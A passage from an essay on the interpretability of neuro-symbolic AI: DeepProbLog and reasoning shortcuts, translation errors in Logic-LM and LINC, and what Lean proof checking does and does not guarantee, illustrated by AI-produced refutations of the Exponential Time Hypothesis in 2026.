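Rudin, who favours short lists of rules, objects more generally that if the second system matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. If it matches 90% of the time, it gives a false account of the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are. Even when the outputs agree, the two systems may have reached them by different steps, like the two proofs about the valve, so an inspector could follow all of the second system's reasoning without learning any of the network's. The proposal could still help predict what a network will do, as long as someone keeps testing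 the predictions.

### Logic with a network inside

Other designs build logic into the system that produces the answer. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) surveys several, including DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. In DeepProbLog, a network supplies the probabilities of basic statements, and a logic program combines them.

The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first picture a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 30% chance of being an 8. It gives the second a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 0. There are two ways to get a sum of 8, as 3 + 5 and as 8 + 0, so its probability is

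0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

An inspector can read both derivations and see how much each contributes, but can't see why the network classified the first picture as a 3. The system can also train the network through the logic. If a training example gives only the correct sum, 8, the system adjusts the network to make 8 more likely, and the network learns to recognize digits although nobody has labelled one.

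This can go wrong even if every answer is right. Suppose the logic program contains the rule that the tank drains if the valve is open or the pipe leaks. A network detects open valves and leaks in photographs, but its only training signal is whether the tank drained. It could learn to report open valves as leaks and leaks as open valves. The system would then always be right about the tank, and each of its proofs would be valid, but whenever just one of the two was present, the proof would start from a false premise. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues (2023) call such errors "reasoning shortcuts". An inspector can catch this error by comparing the premises with the photographs, and labelling some of the photographs should prevent it.

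Differentiable provers also allow symbols to match without being identical. In a 2017 design by Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel, each symbol has a pattern of numbers, and two symbols match to the degree that their patterns are similar. A proof's score is that of its weakest match. Given "the tap is open" and "if the valve is open, the tank drains", the prover might match "tap" to "valve" with a score of 0.8 and derive "the tank drains" with the same score. The inspector can see that the conclusion depends on treating the tap as the valve, and can dispute that match. But the prover learned the two patterns during training, so the proof doesn't show why they are similar.

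Readers also need to know what the numbers mean. Belle gives an example from fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true and "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, so 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.4. By the same rule, if "the tank drains" and its negation both have the value 0.5, then "the tank drains and does not drain" also has the value 0.5, whereas in probability theory a contradiction always has probability 0.

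A third option is to use logic only during training, by penalising the network whenever it breaks a rule. Belle and Marcus warn that the network may still break the rule after training. Some designs guarantee that it won't, but without that guarantee, an inspector who reads the rule learns only what the engineers wanted.

### Lappin's criticism

In *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025), the linguist Lappin distinguishes "injective" models, which put symbolic structure into a network or its training data, from "federative" ones, in which a network and a symbolic program work separately and exchange results. He finds little benefit in injective models. For example, adding grammatical trees to BERT usually raised its scores by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and such gains tend to shrink as ordinary networks get more data. He also doubts that injective models are more transparent, since they still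 compute their outputs with the same nonlinear functions as ordinary networks.

The small gains are evidence against injective models as a way to improve performance, but a design could make a network much easier to inspect without improving its scores. Lappin's point about transparency is more relevant here. A grammatical tree is explicit when it enters BERT, but after a few layers it is mixed with everything else, and an inspector needs probes and interventions to find out what happened to it.

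DeepProbLog fits neither group neatly, because its logic program stays explicit while the network learns through it. The swapped valves and leaks show the drawback, since the network can learn whatever produces the right conclusions.

Lappin is more hopeful about federative models. In one of his examples, from Alex Duchnowski and colleagues (2025), a language model writes a program that states an optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route through several cities, and a conventional solver finds the answer. GPT-4o did significantly better with the solver than on its own. Llama 3.1 70B did not do well with the same solver, so the difference must have come from the programs the models wrote.

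### Errors in translation

Logic-LM, published in 2023 by Liangming Pan and colleagues, applied this division of labour to logic puzzles. A language model translates the puzzle into formal statements, a solver works out what follows, and if the solver reports an error, the model revises its translation. The following results compare Logic-LM using GPT-4 with GPT-4 asked to write out its reasoning.

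| Test set | Written reasoning | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial rules) | 99% | 83% |
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 68% | 80% |
| FOLIO (more natural English) | 71% | 79% |
| Law-school admission questions | 35% | 43% |

LINC, from Theo Olausson, Alex Gu and colleagues in the same year, samples several translations, runs a theorem prover on each, and takes a majority vote. With GPT-4, it scored 26 percentage points higher than written reasoning on ProofWriter and about the same on FOLIO. In a comparison of their mistakes, written reasoning tended to make wrong inferences or miss long chains of inferences. LINC's mistakes came from translations that left out something the English implied, used symbols that lost information, or broke the rules of the formal language.

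Two translations of the valve problem show why some of these errors are worse than others. Suppose the text reads, "Someone left the valve open. If the valve is open, the tank drains." A model might translate the first sentence as LeftOpen(valve) and the second as a rule about Open(valve). A prover treats these as unrelated symbols, so it derives nothing and returns "uncertain", which at least makes the failure noticeable.

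Suppose the text says that the tank drains *only if* the valve is open, and the model translates this as "if the valve is open, the tank drains". Given that the valve is open, the prover derives "the tank drains". The text doesn't support this conclusion, because the tank might also need a pump. But the proof is valid, so no error message will prompt the model to revise the formula. An inspector can find the mistake only by comparing the formula with the English.

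Later systems check the translation itself. In 2025 Hyun Ryu and colleagues had a model break complicated sentences into parts and translate them step by step, then used a solver to compare the candidate formulas. The same year, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon translated each statement several times and accepted the result only if the translations were logically equivalent. They report soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never approved an invalid statement, though it could still fail to approve many valid ones. Comparing translations catches random errors, but not a misreading that every translation shares.

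In all this work, an inspector can see the formal premises, the formal conclusion and the proof that connects them, but not how the language model chose the premises. If the model ignored a sentence because of a remark elsewhere in the prompt, the remark will not appear in the proof.

### What a Lean check guarantees

In mathematics, the premises are mostly settled, so less depends on translation. AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms and earlier results, no matter who wrote the proof. A model can hide an unjustified step in its written reasoning, but the kernel will reject such a step in a Lean proof unless the model exploits a bug in the kernel.

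In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether a list of conditions can all be true together, where each condition offers three options, as "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" did in the proof about Pythagorean triples. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. The hypothesis stated that some constant c > 0 exists such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs about

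2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The number multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The resulting number also shrinks to zero, so the hypothesis is false either way. But the kernel would also have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem, so a person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the intended one. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did so within a day of the announcement and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly states the intended result with the weaker bound.

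This kind of check is often harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass the kernel, so this mistake would come to light, but an accidental change that made a theorem too easy would not. Axiom, an AI company, has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Understanding the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

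Sometimes the formal theorem is clearly different from the one in the paper. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, the paper settles a conjecture from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. "Checked in Lean" therefore means only that a particular file was checked, and translating a paper into that file can introduce the same kind of errors as the translation steps in Logic-LM and LINC.

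The two refutations had another gap of this kind. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the results, reported in November that he had closed the gap with further machine checks, although some connecting steps were still in prose.

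### What readers still had to work out

A checked proof can still leave its readers much to discover. Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the new algorithm does more than try every combination. For the version that achieves the main bound, the input must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm tries every combination on any input that fits into a computer. The refutation is still correct, because the hypothesis concerns what happens as n grows without limit. But the paper doesn't state the threshold, and someone could verify every line without noticing it.

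Readers also wanted a proof they could understand, although simpler proofs weren't needed to establish that the hypothesis is false. By October 28, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted such proofs, with weaker bounds. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page version (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

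In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

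Formal proofs can make it harder to see which steps matter most, because the steps that take the most space are often the least interesting. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a short classical proof whose main idea fits in one formula. Lean also requires a proof that a computer can evaluate that formula quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow hadn't mentioned it in an earlier explanation, but proving it formally is very complicated. Small cases also need separate treatment in Lean, because the argument requires nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, and for k = 3 and n = 5 it is about 3.9. The file gives every step equal prominence, so a reader has to work out which ones contain the main idea.

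### What the proof leaves out about its discovery

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or about ten million words if the output was ordinary English text. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The Lean proof formalizes the result, and its lines need not correspond to anything the model wrote while searching, let alone to its activations.

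The simpler proofs by O'Donnell and by Mazor and Pass justify the result just as well, and they don't describe the models' search either.

Even a system that builds its proof as it goes can leave out the reason for the decisive choice. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, solves geometry problems with a language model and a deduction engine. The engine derives whatever follows from the diagram. If that isn't enough to solve the problem, the model adds a point or line and the engine continues. The finished proof justifies every deduction, but it doesn't explain why the model added that point or line instead of another, although finding it may have been the hardest part of the problem.

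For Belle, this need not count against logic. He repeats an old comparison with aeroplanes, whose builders needed the principles of aerodynamics but did not have to copy feathers. Logic provides a precise standard for what follows from what, and a system can meet that standard however it works inside. This is a good defence of logic as a way to check results, but it means giving up the claim that a proof describes how the machine that found it reasoned. Belle also argues that outsiders can scrutinise a logical representation, which is true of the valve proof but only partly true of the largest Lean projects. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long, and Xena needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory just to compile it.

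Belle and Marcus also describe language models' reasoning about mathematics as "brittle and unreliable", citing work from 2022. The refutations of October 2026 have made that judgment outdated, but they strengthen the case for combining networks with symbolic checkers. Models now produce more mathematics than people have time to read, and a checker lets people rely on the results without understanding how the models work.

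The Lean proofs don't show how the models found those results. Mazor and Pass state at the end of their paper that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own, and that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring definitions and formalising sketches. Lean cannot check this account, so readers have to trust it.
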